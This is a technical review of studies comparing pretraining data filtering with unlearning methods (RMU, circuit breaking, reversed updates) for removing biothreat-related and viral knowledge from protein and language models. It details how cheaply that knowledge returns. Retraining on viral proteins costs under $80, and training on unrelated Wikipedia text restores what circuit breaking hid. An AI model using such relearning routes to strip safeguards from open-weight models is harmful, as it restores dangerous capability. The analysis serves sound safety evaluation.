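For a viral protein of 300 amino acids, a fall of 2.80 points means that about 8 fewer of the probe's 300 choices are right. The share of readable structure lost depends on the unfiltered model's precision, which the paper shows only in charts. If that precision were 30%, the filter would have removed about a tenth of the readable structure, and if it were 10%, more than a quarter. Unless the unfiltered model was very poor at viral contacts, the probe can still read most of that structure from a model trained on no viral proteins. The rules of protein folding are evidently general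 enough to learn from the proteins of cellular organisms.

Some of the remaining precision again comes from close relatives of the viral proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, removing these relatives as well roughly doubled the fall in precision, from 1.70 to 3.60 points. Even then, the loss was small compared with what one might expect from removing all viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of these changes. Their significance tests don't cover this, because they measure variation between proteins, not between runs. The non-viral results give a rough idea of the noise. At 650 million weights, the four filters changed non-viral precision by between −0.57 and +0.73 points, with no obvious reason to expect a pattern. The 2.80-point fall on viral proteins is well outside that range,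 but the 0.60-point rise on non-viral proteins is within it, so the rise is weak evidence that leaving out viruses helps with anything else.

### Mostly retroviruses

The increase in loss is uneven across viral families, which the averages don't show. In the largest model trained without any viruses, retroviruses account for about 77.5% of the total increase in viral loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. They make up only 18% of the viral test proteins and 3% of the viral proteins removed from training.

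Based on these figures, the loss rose by roughly 0.75 on a typical retroviral protein and by roughly 0.05 on other viral proteins. The model therefore became about half as likely to fill in the right amino acid in retroviral proteins, and about 5% less likely in other viral proteins.

The mutation test shows the same pattern. The correlation fell by 0.342 across the six retroviral experiments, which is over half of the total fall across all 31 experiments. Retroviruses are also the only family with a statistically clear decline. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by 0.018.

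Filtering had little effect on the other families because the unfiltered model had learned less about them, not because the models had learned them from cellular proteins. The unfiltered model's loss was 1.05 on retroviruses and 1.64 on its next-best family. In the two largest model sizes, the widest filter tended to do the most harm on the families that the unfiltered model predicted best. A small change after filtering can therefore mean either that the concept survived or that the model never learned it.

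Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, give a different reason why models do well on retroviruses. Cells contain many close counterparts of retroviral proteins, so a model trained on cellular proteins should already predict retroviral ones well. If that were the main reason, removing the viruses and keeping the counterparts should have done little harm to performance on retroviruses, but that performance fell the most. The counterparts may still help, since the filtered model's loss on retroviruses is about 1.8 by the estimate above, not far above the unfiltered model's loss on its next-best family.

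Maiwald and colleagues tested narrower filters that removed only the virus families that infect humans, or only those that infect organisms with cell nuclei. The loss rose mainly on the removed families and hardly changed on the rest. The few remaining families with large changes had too few test proteins for a reliable average. Models seem to learn viruses family by family, with little sign of general knowledge about viruses that carries over between families.

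This is good news for a developer who wants to remove a few dangerous families and keep the others. It also fits the idea that models can rebuild rules more easily than arbitrary details. All proteins share the same folding rules, so a model can still predict contacts quite well after filtering. Those rules don't determine the exact sequence of a retroviral protein, because many other sequences would also fold.

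### Eighty dollars of computing

A model pretrained without viral proteins may still get better at viral tasks through further training that also excludes them. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest models further on measured mutation effects in non-viral proteins only. For the model with the widest filter, this raised the correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before the extra training. On 16 other viral experiments, unrelated to any viral protein in the study's mutation training data, it closed 33% of the gap.

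The 63% figure overstates the recovery, because the unfiltered model also improves with the same training. When both models receive it, the gap between them shrinks only from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the filtered model's gain came from getting better at predicting mutations in general, which required no knowledge of viruses.

Training the filtered models on the removed viral proteins brought them level, on average, with their unfiltered counterparts in both loss and mutation prediction. The most expensive case was matching the unfiltered loss with the largest model, which took 47 to 79 US dollars of rented computing, less than half a percent of the computation used to pretrain that model. The training also restored internal structure. In the filtered model with 650 million weights, the contact probe became 1.87 points more precise on viral proteins than in the unfiltered model. Performance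 on non-viral proteins fell slightly.

The filtered model needed little data to learn viral proteins, but this does not show that it already had hidden knowledge of viruses. The unfiltered model also learned them from a small amount of data, since they made up under 1% of its training set, perhaps 2.8 billion tokens if viral proteins are of average length. The filtered model needed between a quarter and a half as much. It already had broad knowledge of proteins in general and lacked only a small amount specific to viruses, which a model with that general knowledge can learn quickly. Training a network with random weights on the same viral proteins would show how much the general knowledge helps, but the study does not include this comparison.

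Recovery took more compute in larger models. They learned more from each step but had a larger gap to close, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that they needed more tokens, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found in language models. The trend is clear up to 650 million weights. Between the two largest sizes, the ranges overlap after adjusting for the extra compute a bigger model uses per token, so the increase there may reflect little more than size.

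The price excludes the work of finding suitable data, but this omission matters little for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. The price is also based only on how well the models predict viral proteins, and nobody knows how to convert a change in loss or correlation into a change in the danger a model poses.

Longer training would probably have widened the gaps. The models trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and at 650 million weights the increase in viral loss from filtering was still growing at every checkpoint. All 23 models also share the ESM-2 architecture, which is relatively weak on viruses among protein models. A stronger model could lose more of its ability on viruses, but it might also be better at inferring viral proteins from cellular ones.

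### Models released without viruses

Two well-known biological models were released publicly with viral data removed from their training sets, and both differ from ESM-2 in design. ESM3-open has 1.4 billion parameters and handles protein structure and function as well as sequence. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the model's developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers found that the removal made its predictions of viral mutations much worse and did little harm elsewhere.

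Viral proteins were nevertheless linearly separable from cellular ones in ESM3-open's activations when Bigot and colleagues fitted linear probes to 13 protein models. The same was true of the models that had trained on viruses. The researchers used 5,203 proteins from viruses that infect humans and 5,197 from cells, and kept similar proteins on the same side of the split between training and test data so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising near-copies. The probes did better than classifiers that used only a protein's length, its mix of amino acids or its mix of adjacent amino acid pairs.

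The probe may partly be detecting how unfamiliar a protein is to the model. In ESM3-open, a single direction accounts for 67% of the variation in the activations, and a protein's position along it correlates closely with how badly the model predicts that protein (rank correlation 0.935). Cellular proteins lie towards one end, random strings of amino acids at the other, and viral proteins in between. This resembles the suggestion that filtered language models recognise medicine by words they were not trained on.

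Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the probes' success, because a classifier that used only how hard the proteins were to predict did worse. When Bigot and colleagues left a virus family out of a probe's training data, the probe could usually still recognise it, with an average AUC above 0.96. The probes had the most trouble with retroviruses, the family whose proteins are closest to cellular ones.

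So viruses have enough in common for a probe to recognise a new family, although training a model on some families hardly improves its predictions for the rest. Recognition is the weakest of the three levels described at the start, and here too it is possible when the model has never trained on an example. However, the probes needed thousands of labelled viral proteins, and Bigot and colleagues didn't compare them with probes on an untrained network. ESM3-open may have no category of viruses itself, since a probe with enough labels could construct one from the model's activations.

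The second released model is the DNA model Evo 2, with versions of 7 and 40 billion weights. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe excluding the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with cell nuclei, such as people, other animals and plants, while keeping those of viruses that infect bacteria. The finished model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and the probabilities it gave to mutated proteins of human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked. In safety tests described in Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the model's attempts to generate proteins from dangerous viruses were "effectively random".

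All of these tests measure output. The probe of Evo 2 described earlier, from *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, was weak evidence that the model's internal representations still carry signals about the excluded viruses. The ESM-2 results make this more plausible, since contacts in viral proteins could still be read from models trained without any viral proteins. They also suggest that some of Evo 2's failure on viral mutations may be due to the difficulty of viruses rather than the filter. At 150 million weights and below, ESM-2 models trained on viruses did not predict viral mutations detectably better than those trained without them.

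## What it takes to restore filtered and unlearned knowledge

Retraining the filtered protein models on viruses cost less than eighty dollars in computing, but the quick recovery didn't show that the models already contained knowledge of viruses. Relearning tests on language models have the same limitation, though researchers have been able to compare the results for filtered models with those for unlearned ones, which certainly contained the knowledge before unlearning.

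### Suppressed or absent

Relearning tests work because a small change to the weights may be enough to unblock knowledge that a model still has, whereas a model without that knowledge has to learn each fact from text. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of training after pretraining as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact.

The useful quantity is a ratio. If T is the number of tokens a model needs to reach some target score, one compares

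r = T(unlearned model) / T(model that never had the knowledge).

If r is far below 1, the unlearned model kept something that the other model lacks. If r is close to 1, the test has found no sign of leftover knowledge. T alone is weak evidence of leftover knowledge, because related knowledge also speeds up learning. A Spanish speaker learns Portuguese much faster than a Korean speaker does, even when neither starts with any Portuguese. This may be why filtering lasts better for some subjects than others, since a model missing only a narrow topic still has nearly all the related knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, current studies suggest that removing a whole field of science has durable effects, while removing a niche topic within one does not.

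Accuracy gains are also hard to compare between a model that starts at 25% and one that starts at 35%, because the first has more to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles this by saving each unlearned model at many stages and comparing only saved versions with nearly the same accuracy on the forget domain.

A model can also seem to resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gave 11 unlearned versions of a model with 8 billion weights a modest amount of retraining. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on questions about biology and cybersecurity, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. A relearning test should therefore also check that the model still works on other tasks.

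Researchers can avoid part of the problem with related knowledge by training on text unrelated to the missing subject. Such text can't teach the subject, so if the ability comes back, it must already have been in the weights. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless further training should not restore the target content in a model retrained without it, but tends to restore it in an unlearned model.

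### RMU and circuit breaking

The studies below compare filtering with two unlearning methods. Both leave the output alone and train the model to change its internal activations.

RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced the biothreat questions used earlier. Let h be the edited model's activation vector for a token at some chosen layer, and h₀ the vector that the original model computes for the same token. RMU minimises

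average of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget-domain text + α · average of ‖h − h₀‖² over other text.

Here u is a random direction, chosen once and then fixed, c sets the target vector's length, and α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. Every token in a medical text then has nearly the same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little information about the text.

Rathi and Radford applied this at the middle layer of each model and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it. Their largest model has 32 layers, so 29 kept the weights they had when the model had medical knowledge. That knowledge is therefore unlikely to be gone.

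Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), gives the activations no particular destination. It only penalises them for pointing the way they used to:

a · average of max(0, cos(h, h₀)) over forget-domain text + b · average of ‖h − h₀‖ over other text,

where cos(h, h₀) = h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖), and a and b are weights. The penalty stops once the two vectors are at right angles, where the cosine is 0. The paper also tried RMU's objective for its own purpose, which was to stop models from producing harmful answers, and found that training failed to converge. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking at six layers of their biology models. The hope was to scramble the processing of the forget domain so thoroughly that no weighted sum of the activations could recover information about it.

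### Three hundred million tokens of biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest relearning test of this kind. They trained their filtered and unlearned models on 24,453 papers about biothreat-related biology in two passes, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 weight updates. Among ten earlier studies that they list, the longest run was 3,000 updates on far less text, and several stopped before 20, so those studies could only test whether a model resists relearning over shorter runs.

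The filtered models resisted the training much better than those with circuit breaking throughout the run. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed existing methods by more than a factor of ten. The filtered models may still have learned some of the material, and the paper gives the intermediate scores only in charts. But the training text was about as relevant as it could be, since it included the papers that the exam writers had used for their questions.

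The 305 million tokens in the relearning run are about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. A better comparison is with the biothreat-related text in the unfiltered model's training data, an estimated 20 billion tokens, of which the relearning run supplied the equivalent of about 1.5%. The estimate assumes that the documents the strong filter removed, 8 to 9% of the total, were of average length and that 44% of them belonged to the forget domain (the filter's measured precision). The protein models needed between a quarter and a half as much virus data as their unfiltered counterparts were trained on. By comparison, the biology run stopped very early, and a model that had to learn the subject from scratch should still have been well behind.

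So the result is consistent with real ignorance, but it gives little evidence of what would happen with ten times more text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this. Anyone who can run a hundred updates can probably run many more, so computing is unlikely to be the obstacle. They think the obstacle might be getting good text, because the WMDP collections and exams cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* goes further, saying that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome.

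Newer unlearning methods have the same problem. *BLADE* (2026) compares eight of them on a test with invented facts. The two that did best in one of its comparisons both did worse after the researchers trained the models on the forgotten material for one pass.

### Wikipedia undoes circuit breaking

In a more telling experiment, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the training with unrelated Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions didn't change, but the models with circuit breaking rapidly regained their knowledge.

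Those articles can't have supplied the answers, even if some touch on biology, because the filtered models were trained on the same articles and did not improve. The filtered models serve here as a retrained reference, and their results strongly suggest that circuit breaking left the facts in the weights. Ordinary training presumably moved the activations back towards directions that the untouched parts of the network could use.

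The conclusion is weaker for the filtered models. Their unchanged scores rule out a shallow block that any training would remove. But the models could still have a partial concept, such as a rough understanding of how viruses enter cells, that was never good enough for them to pick the right answer and that training on Wikipedia articles didn't improve.

### With the passage in view

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what the models could do when given the missing fact, without any relearning. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the same collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard before reading the abstract but trivial afterward. The tested models received only the question in the closed-book version, and the abstract as well in the open-book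 version.

The filtered models' good open-book results, mentioned earlier, don't fully support the conclusion that they have most of the concepts of virology and lack only the particular facts. Questions that are easy for a layperson with the text at hand require only careful reading and perhaps some general biology. For example, if a passage states that wimbrel factor blocks the uptake of dorsin, two invented terms, a reader can say what blocks the uptake of dorsin without having a concept of either.

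The models must at least be able to follow a technical abstract full of words that were rare in their training data, keep track of which thing does what to which, and match a reworded question to the right sentence. To test whether they also use their own knowledge of virology, one could replace the technical terms in each abstract and question with invented ones. If only the unfiltered model got worse, it had been drawing on concepts that the filtered model lacks. Another test would be to ask questions that require combining the abstract with information it leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues ran neither test.

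The models with circuit breaking answered questions badly even with the abstract in front of them. This is odd for models that are supposed to have forgotten something, since a person who had never heard of a virus could answer many of the questions from the text. Circuit breaking had interfered with reading about the subject, but a little training on Wikipedia could still recover the stored facts. Filtering kept the facts out without interfering with reading.

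Filtering and circuit breaking therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and models that had both resisted the open-book questions. These models also held up better when the prompt contained 16 worked examples of other biothreat questions, a test on which filtering alone had done worse than circuit breaking. But no model, whatever its safeguards, resisted further training on biology papers followed by open-book questions, because the training removed the interference from circuit breaking and the passage supplied the knowledge that filtering had left out.

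### A factor of 13 or a factor of 1.5

In their relearning test, Rathi and Radford trained each model until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, rather than on a fixed amount of data. The table gives the number of tokens each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed, as a multiple of the number the RMU model needed.

| Model | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document-level filtering | 1.5 |
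| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

The paper's claim that filtering is about ten times as robust as unlearning is based on token removal. Document-level filtering, which developers mostly use, was barely better than RMU on this test. The ratio r from the start of this section is therefore either 0.67 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model stands in for one that never had the knowledge. Neither is a perfect stand-in. The document-filtered model was trained on a good deal of medicine in documents that passed the filter, so it also started with some medical knowledge. The token-removal model had to adapt to words it had hardly ever encountered in training, as well as learn what they mean.

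Among the token-level methods, the model trained with loss masking, which had read the medical words, needed about a quarter as many tokens as the model trained with token removal. This suggests that reading the words taught the model something useful, though perhaps no more than familiarity with the words themselves. The probes and sample answers discussed earlier gave no consistent sign of this.

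The RMU model also recovered in a different pattern. Its loss on medical text started at 10.73, three times as high as the token-removal model's. At that loss, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 46,000, not much better than picking at random from its vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The token-removal model gave it a probability of about 1 in 36, even though it had been kept from medicine far more strictly than the others. RMU had thus made its model much worse at medical text than ignorance would, but most of the damage disappeared within a couple of updates, while the filtered models improved gradually.

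Larger models recovered faster relative to their pretraining compute with both methods. The trend was steeper for RMU, so the gap between unlearning and filtering grew with size. The gap also varies between studies. In the experiments with removable weights, relearning Wikipedia biology took more than six times as many tokens after even the weaker filter as after RMU. Those models were smaller, so the trend with size can't explain why the gap was larger than in Rathi and Radford's test. The subject, filter and RMU settings also differed.

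### Training against the withheld text

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers their filter had rejected, giving them false content, and added the results to the last stage of pretraining. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real facts, at least on multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the false papers often raised the scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions.

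Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a simpler use for filtered text that worked better. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text and kept the most medical quarter of what they removed as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary updates, they trained the model for one update on these examples, minimising the log-probability of each next token instead of maximising it. This makes the medical text less probable and adds about 2% to the training compute.

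They then counted tokens as Rathi and Radford had. RMU needs slightly more tokens than filtering alone, rather than fewer, because this study applied RMU on top of filtering.

| Weights | Filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
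| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

*Millions of medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.*

At the largest size, relearning took 20 times as many tokens with the reversed updates as with filtering alone. The updates did little harm elsewhere, since the loss on general text was within 0.01 of the unfiltered model's and the model lost less biology knowledge than the one with token removal. Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings at that size and pretrained each model only once, so the exact trend is uncertain. However, the jump from 3 times to 20 is too large for these factors alone to explain.

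The timing of the reversed objective seems to be essential. When it was applied to the same documents after pretraining, with a term to protect other abilities, a filtered model with 521 million weights needed only 1.06 times as many tokens to regain the knowledge as it did with filtering alone. When the objective was spread through pretraining, the model needed 13.5 times as many.

### Matching the loss without learning the medicine

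The filtered model with a billion weights caught up after only about 100,000 tokens, or perhaps twenty research papers, in two or three updates. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 3,000 times as much text. A model can't learn medicine from twenty papers, so the tests must be measuring different things.

The target explains most of this. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, with no special training on research papers. Before relearning, the filtered model's loss on those papers was only 0.21 higher, so it gave the right token about four fifths of the probability that the unfiltered model did. A model can close a gap that small by learning the style of the papers, such as their headings, stock phrases and common words, without learning what any drug does.

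To check for this, Glarou and Jaggi also measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions at the point when it matched the unfiltered model on medical papers. For models with 521 million weights, the table shows the excess loss over the unfiltered model.

| Method | Before relearning | When the loss on papers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |
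| Filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Filtering with reversed updates | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered model had caught up with the unfiltered model on papers but had not closed any of the gap on questions. Its excess loss of 1.54 on questions means it still gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The slight worsening on questions probably reflects the change of style, since loss on general questions also rose a little. Token counts based on the loss on papers, including the factors of 13 and 1.5 above, are therefore a better measure of the training needed to predict medical prose than of the training needed to regain medical knowledge.

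The row for RMU shows that applying it to the filtered model raised the loss on questions far above the filtered model's own. By the time the model could predict papers again, that loss had fallen almost all the way back to the filtered model's level.

Glarou and Jaggi continued training their two largest models on up to 16 million tokens of medical papers. The models trained with reversed updates remained worse at medical questions than those trained with filtering alone. By the end, the reversed-update models matched the token-removal models.

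Slower relearning doesn't show that the reversed updates removed more of the concept than filtering alone. Before relearning, the largest model's loss on medical papers was 8 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 higher for filtering alone. Like RMU, the method made the model much worse at predicting medical text than a model that had never trained on it. To make medical text improbable while leaving biology mostly alone, a model needs some way of telling the two apart, so this model may recognise medicine better than a filtered one that never saw the documents.

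A high starting loss doesn't predict slow relearning. Training procedures keep running averages of past corrections, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept one set for the ordinary updates and another for the reversed ones. When a model with 113 million weights used a single set for both, its excess loss on medical papers was 11.0 instead of 0.5, but nearly all of that excess disappeared in the first few updates of retraining. The model needed 1.62 times as many tokens to relearn the material as a model trained with filtering alone, while the model with separate sets needed 1.66 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the models that resist longer have less medical knowledge left or have it arranged in a way that is harder to use in further training, and they suggest examining the representations to find out.

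## Unlearned models compared with models that never saw the data

Relearning tests measure how quickly an ability comes back. To see what unlearning leaves inside a model, researchers can compare its activations directly with those of a reference model retrained without the data. Retraining a language model takes more computing power than most researchers have, so most of these studies use small image classifiers. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten reference models in 59 minutes of computing time on one graphics processor.

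### Centred kernel alignment

Two networks that start from different random weights usually store the same information in different units, so comparing them unit by unit is meaningless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the two networks arrange the same pictures relative to one another. Let X be a table with one row per picture, which holds the first network's activation vector for that picture, and let Y be the same table for the second network. After subtracting each column's average from that column,

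CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

The entry in row i and column j of XXᵀ is the dot product of the vectors for pictures i and j, so XXᵀ records how similarly the network represents every pair of pictures. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖XXᵀ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two networks' matrices, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's activation vectors or rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change CKA.

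Suppose that four tiny networks each have a single unit and process three pictures.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Aeroplane | CKA with network A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −10 | −10 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With one unit, the formula reduces to the squared correlation between two rows of the table. For A and C it gives (1 − 2 − 2)² / (6 · 6) = 0.25. A and B match perfectly, despite looking very different, because both group the cat with the dog and place the aeroplane elsewhere. C groups the cat with the aeroplane. D separates the cat from the dog, which A doesn't do at all.

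### Zero accuracy on aeroplanes

Yong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training pictures per class. They trained a network on all ten classes and applied seven unlearning methods to make it forget aeroplanes. They trained the reference networks on only the other nine classes.

They also fitted a linear probe to each network's last-layer activations, using labelled pictures from all ten classes, including aeroplanes. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

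| Model | Accuracy on aeroplanes | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained models, on aeroplanes | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 49.4% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 54.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
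| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 70.2% |

Five of the seven methods succeeded almost perfectly when judged by the network's outputs. They stopped it from recognising aeroplanes and did little harm to the other classes. None of the seven, however, produced a model close to the retrained ones in CKA. Retrained models differ from one another because training involves chance, but their CKA scores with each other were between about 0.78 and 0.84. Four of the unlearned models were further from the retrained models than the original model was. The other three closed between a tenth and a quarter of the gap between the original and retrained models.

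The probe ranks the methods differently than CKA does. SCRUB, which trains the network to match the original network's outputs on retained pictures and diverge from them on forgotten ones, almost matches retraining on the probe but scores only 0.517 in CKA. POUR-P has one of the best CKA scores and the worst probe score. The rankings probably differ because this CKA score uses only pictures of aeroplanes, so it measures how the network arranges them relative to each other, while the probe tests whether aeroplanes as a group are separate from birds and ships. An unlearning method can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a single representation test is not enough either.

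Yong and colleagues also measured the size and direction of the shift each method caused in the average activation vector. On aeroplanes, SCRUB's shift was in almost the same direction as retraining's, with a cosine of 0.925. On the nine retained classes, the cosine was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for another retrained model, and SCRUB's shift was more than four times as large as retraining's. SCRUB therefore changed the model's representations of these classes considerably, even though accuracy on them remained intact.

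SCRUB's good probe score may not hold in other settings. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that a probe recovered about 75% of the examples in a class on which the SCRUB model's own accuracy was 0%. When Yong and colleagues used a larger network and a dataset with 100 classes, accuracy on the forgotten class was still 68% after SCRUB.

### Why a probe can read a class the model never saw

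The retrained models had never trained on a labelled aeroplane, yet the probe recognised 45% of the aeroplanes. This is partly because the probe itself was trained on thousands of labelled aeroplanes. It only needs the network to provide useful features, and training on the other nine classes produces many of them. A network that has to recognise birds and ships will probably respond to wings, open sky and long smooth shapes. Yong and colleagues had also trained the networks briefly on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset whose 100 classes include rockets but not aeroplanes, so the networks didn't start from random weights.

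Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, added an untrained network as a control, which this study lacks. Their test averages the activation vectors of only five labelled pictures of the forgotten class, then checks whether the vectors of other pictures of that class lie closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. They repeated the test with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the forgotten one.

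The test recovered 25.5% of the forgotten class from an untrained network, 41.5% from a retrained network that never saw the class, and about 93% from unlearned networks. The untrained network beat guessing by about 15 points because random weights preserve some colour and texture. Learning the other nine classes added another 16 points. Only the remaining 52 points, the gap between the unlearned networks and the retrained one, are evidence of failed unlearning.

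On CIFAR-100 the same test recovered 22.4% from the untrained network, 25.5% from the retrained one and 25.5 to 27.4% from the unlearned ones. A test that barely separates a trained network from an untrained one can't detect much, so the similar scores don't show that unlearning worked as well as retraining. Habbati and colleagues attribute the small differences to the dataset's finer classes, which overlap in appearance.

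They also measured how tightly the forgotten CIFAR-10 class clusters, on a scale where 0 means that it blends into the other classes. The original and unlearned models scored about 0.6 to 0.7, and the retrained model scored close to 0. So a probe can still separate many of these pictures from others using the retrained model's representations, but they don't form a distinct cluster there. Training on the class had produced this clustering, and unlearning didn't remove it.

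The unlearning method in this study, SalUn, updates only the half of the weights that seem most relevant to the forgotten class. Updating a random half of the weights, or all of them, worked just as well. Before any weights were selected, about 92% of the squared gradient norm on the forgotten class was in the last part of the network, so all three versions mainly changed the same late layers and left the earlier ones nearly unchanged.

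### Deleting single records

CKA summarises a whole set of examples, so it is unsuitable for checking whether a model has forgotten one person's record. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) instead compares vectors record by record, which requires the unlearned and retrained models to have the same random starting weights. It averages the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the deleted records, then subtracts the median similarity for the retained records. The result should be 0 if unlearning changed the vectors for the deleted records as retraining would.

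Cosma and Finke tested four unlearning methods on ten datasets of tabular records, such as credit and medical data, and deleted 1, 5 or 10% of the records. Every method passed the usual output tests. The representation score differed significantly from 0 in all 12 combinations of method and deletion size, and was below 0 in 10 of them. But the differences are tiny and depend on a choice in the formula. When Cosma and Finke replaced the median with the mean and used a simpler significance test, only 3 combinations remained significant, and the sign reversed in 5. Their results suggest that deleting scattered records leaves much weaker traces than deleting a whole class.

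### When deletion adds a feature

A different activation pattern doesn't matter by itself if the model's answers are the same. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show why it starts to matter once anyone trains the model further. Let φ(x) be the activation vector that the final layer receives for input x. If one updates only that final layer, with one step on example i, the prediction for example j changes by

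−η · (φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ)) · gᵢ,

where η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction for example i. The middle factor is the same dot product that appears in CKA. Two models can agree on every answer today and disagree after a single update, because they differ in which examples they treat as similar.

Dolgova and colleagues then construct a case in which an unlearned model has to learn something new, as well as lose something, to match a retrained one.

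Each example in their construction has a label of +1 or −1 and three input numbers. The first is a shortcut: it always has the same sign as the label. The other two matter only together, through their product. This is the classic XOR problem (short for "exclusive or"), in which one has to know whether two inputs match and neither input helps alone. In 99% of the examples, the product has the same sign as the label. In the remaining 1%, which someone will later delete, it has the opposite sign. The product has a size of 0.01 in the first group and 0.99 in the second, so its average agreement with the label over all the data is

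0.99 · 0.01 − 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.

A network trained on everything therefore gets no net benefit from the product and learns only the shortcut. Once the 1% is deleted, both the product and the shortcut predict the label perfectly. In a retrained network, the weight on the shortcut grows steadily, but the weights that compute the product grow in proportion to their own size and eventually overtake it. Dolgova and colleagues prove that, as training continues, the shortcut's strength becomes negligible relative to the product's. This holds however small the deleted share is. The retrained model therefore relies on a feature that the original model never had.

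Unlearning with little compute doesn't reproduce this switch. When the original network is trained on random labels for the deleted examples, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the new feature's settles at (1 − ε) / 2ε, where ε is the fraction of the data deleted. When ε is 1%, this ratio is 49.5, whereas retraining drives it to 0. Raising the loss on the deleted examples eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

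The construction proves that such a switch is possible, but it gives little evidence of how common such switches are. The deleted examples are few, but each carries the product 99 times as strongly as a retained one, and the two groups cancel exactly. Few real datasets will be balanced this exactly.

### What the missing features cost

To look for the effect in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and removed 20 of the 100 classes, one from each group of related classes. They extracted the main patterns in each network's activations and treated patterns that recur across training runs as features. For each feature t of the retrained models, they found the best-correlated pattern in the unlearned models and turned the mismatch into a penalty dₜ between 0 and 1. The overall discrepancy is

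D = √(Σ wₜ² dₜ² / Σ wₜ²),

where wₜ is the feature's strength. It is 0 if the unlearned models contain a good match for every retrained feature.

Retraining removed some features of the original models and added others, in similar amounts. The researchers then froze each network and fitted a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. Retrained networks reached 90.3% accuracy and the original ones 89.7%, so leaving out a fifth of the training data did not reduce accuracy on this new task. Networks from the eight unlearning methods scored between 75.5 and 89.7%. The best of these had barely changed from the original, and methods that lacked more of the retrained networks' features tended to score lower. Across the ten published averages, the correlation between discrepancy and accuracy works out at about −0.91.

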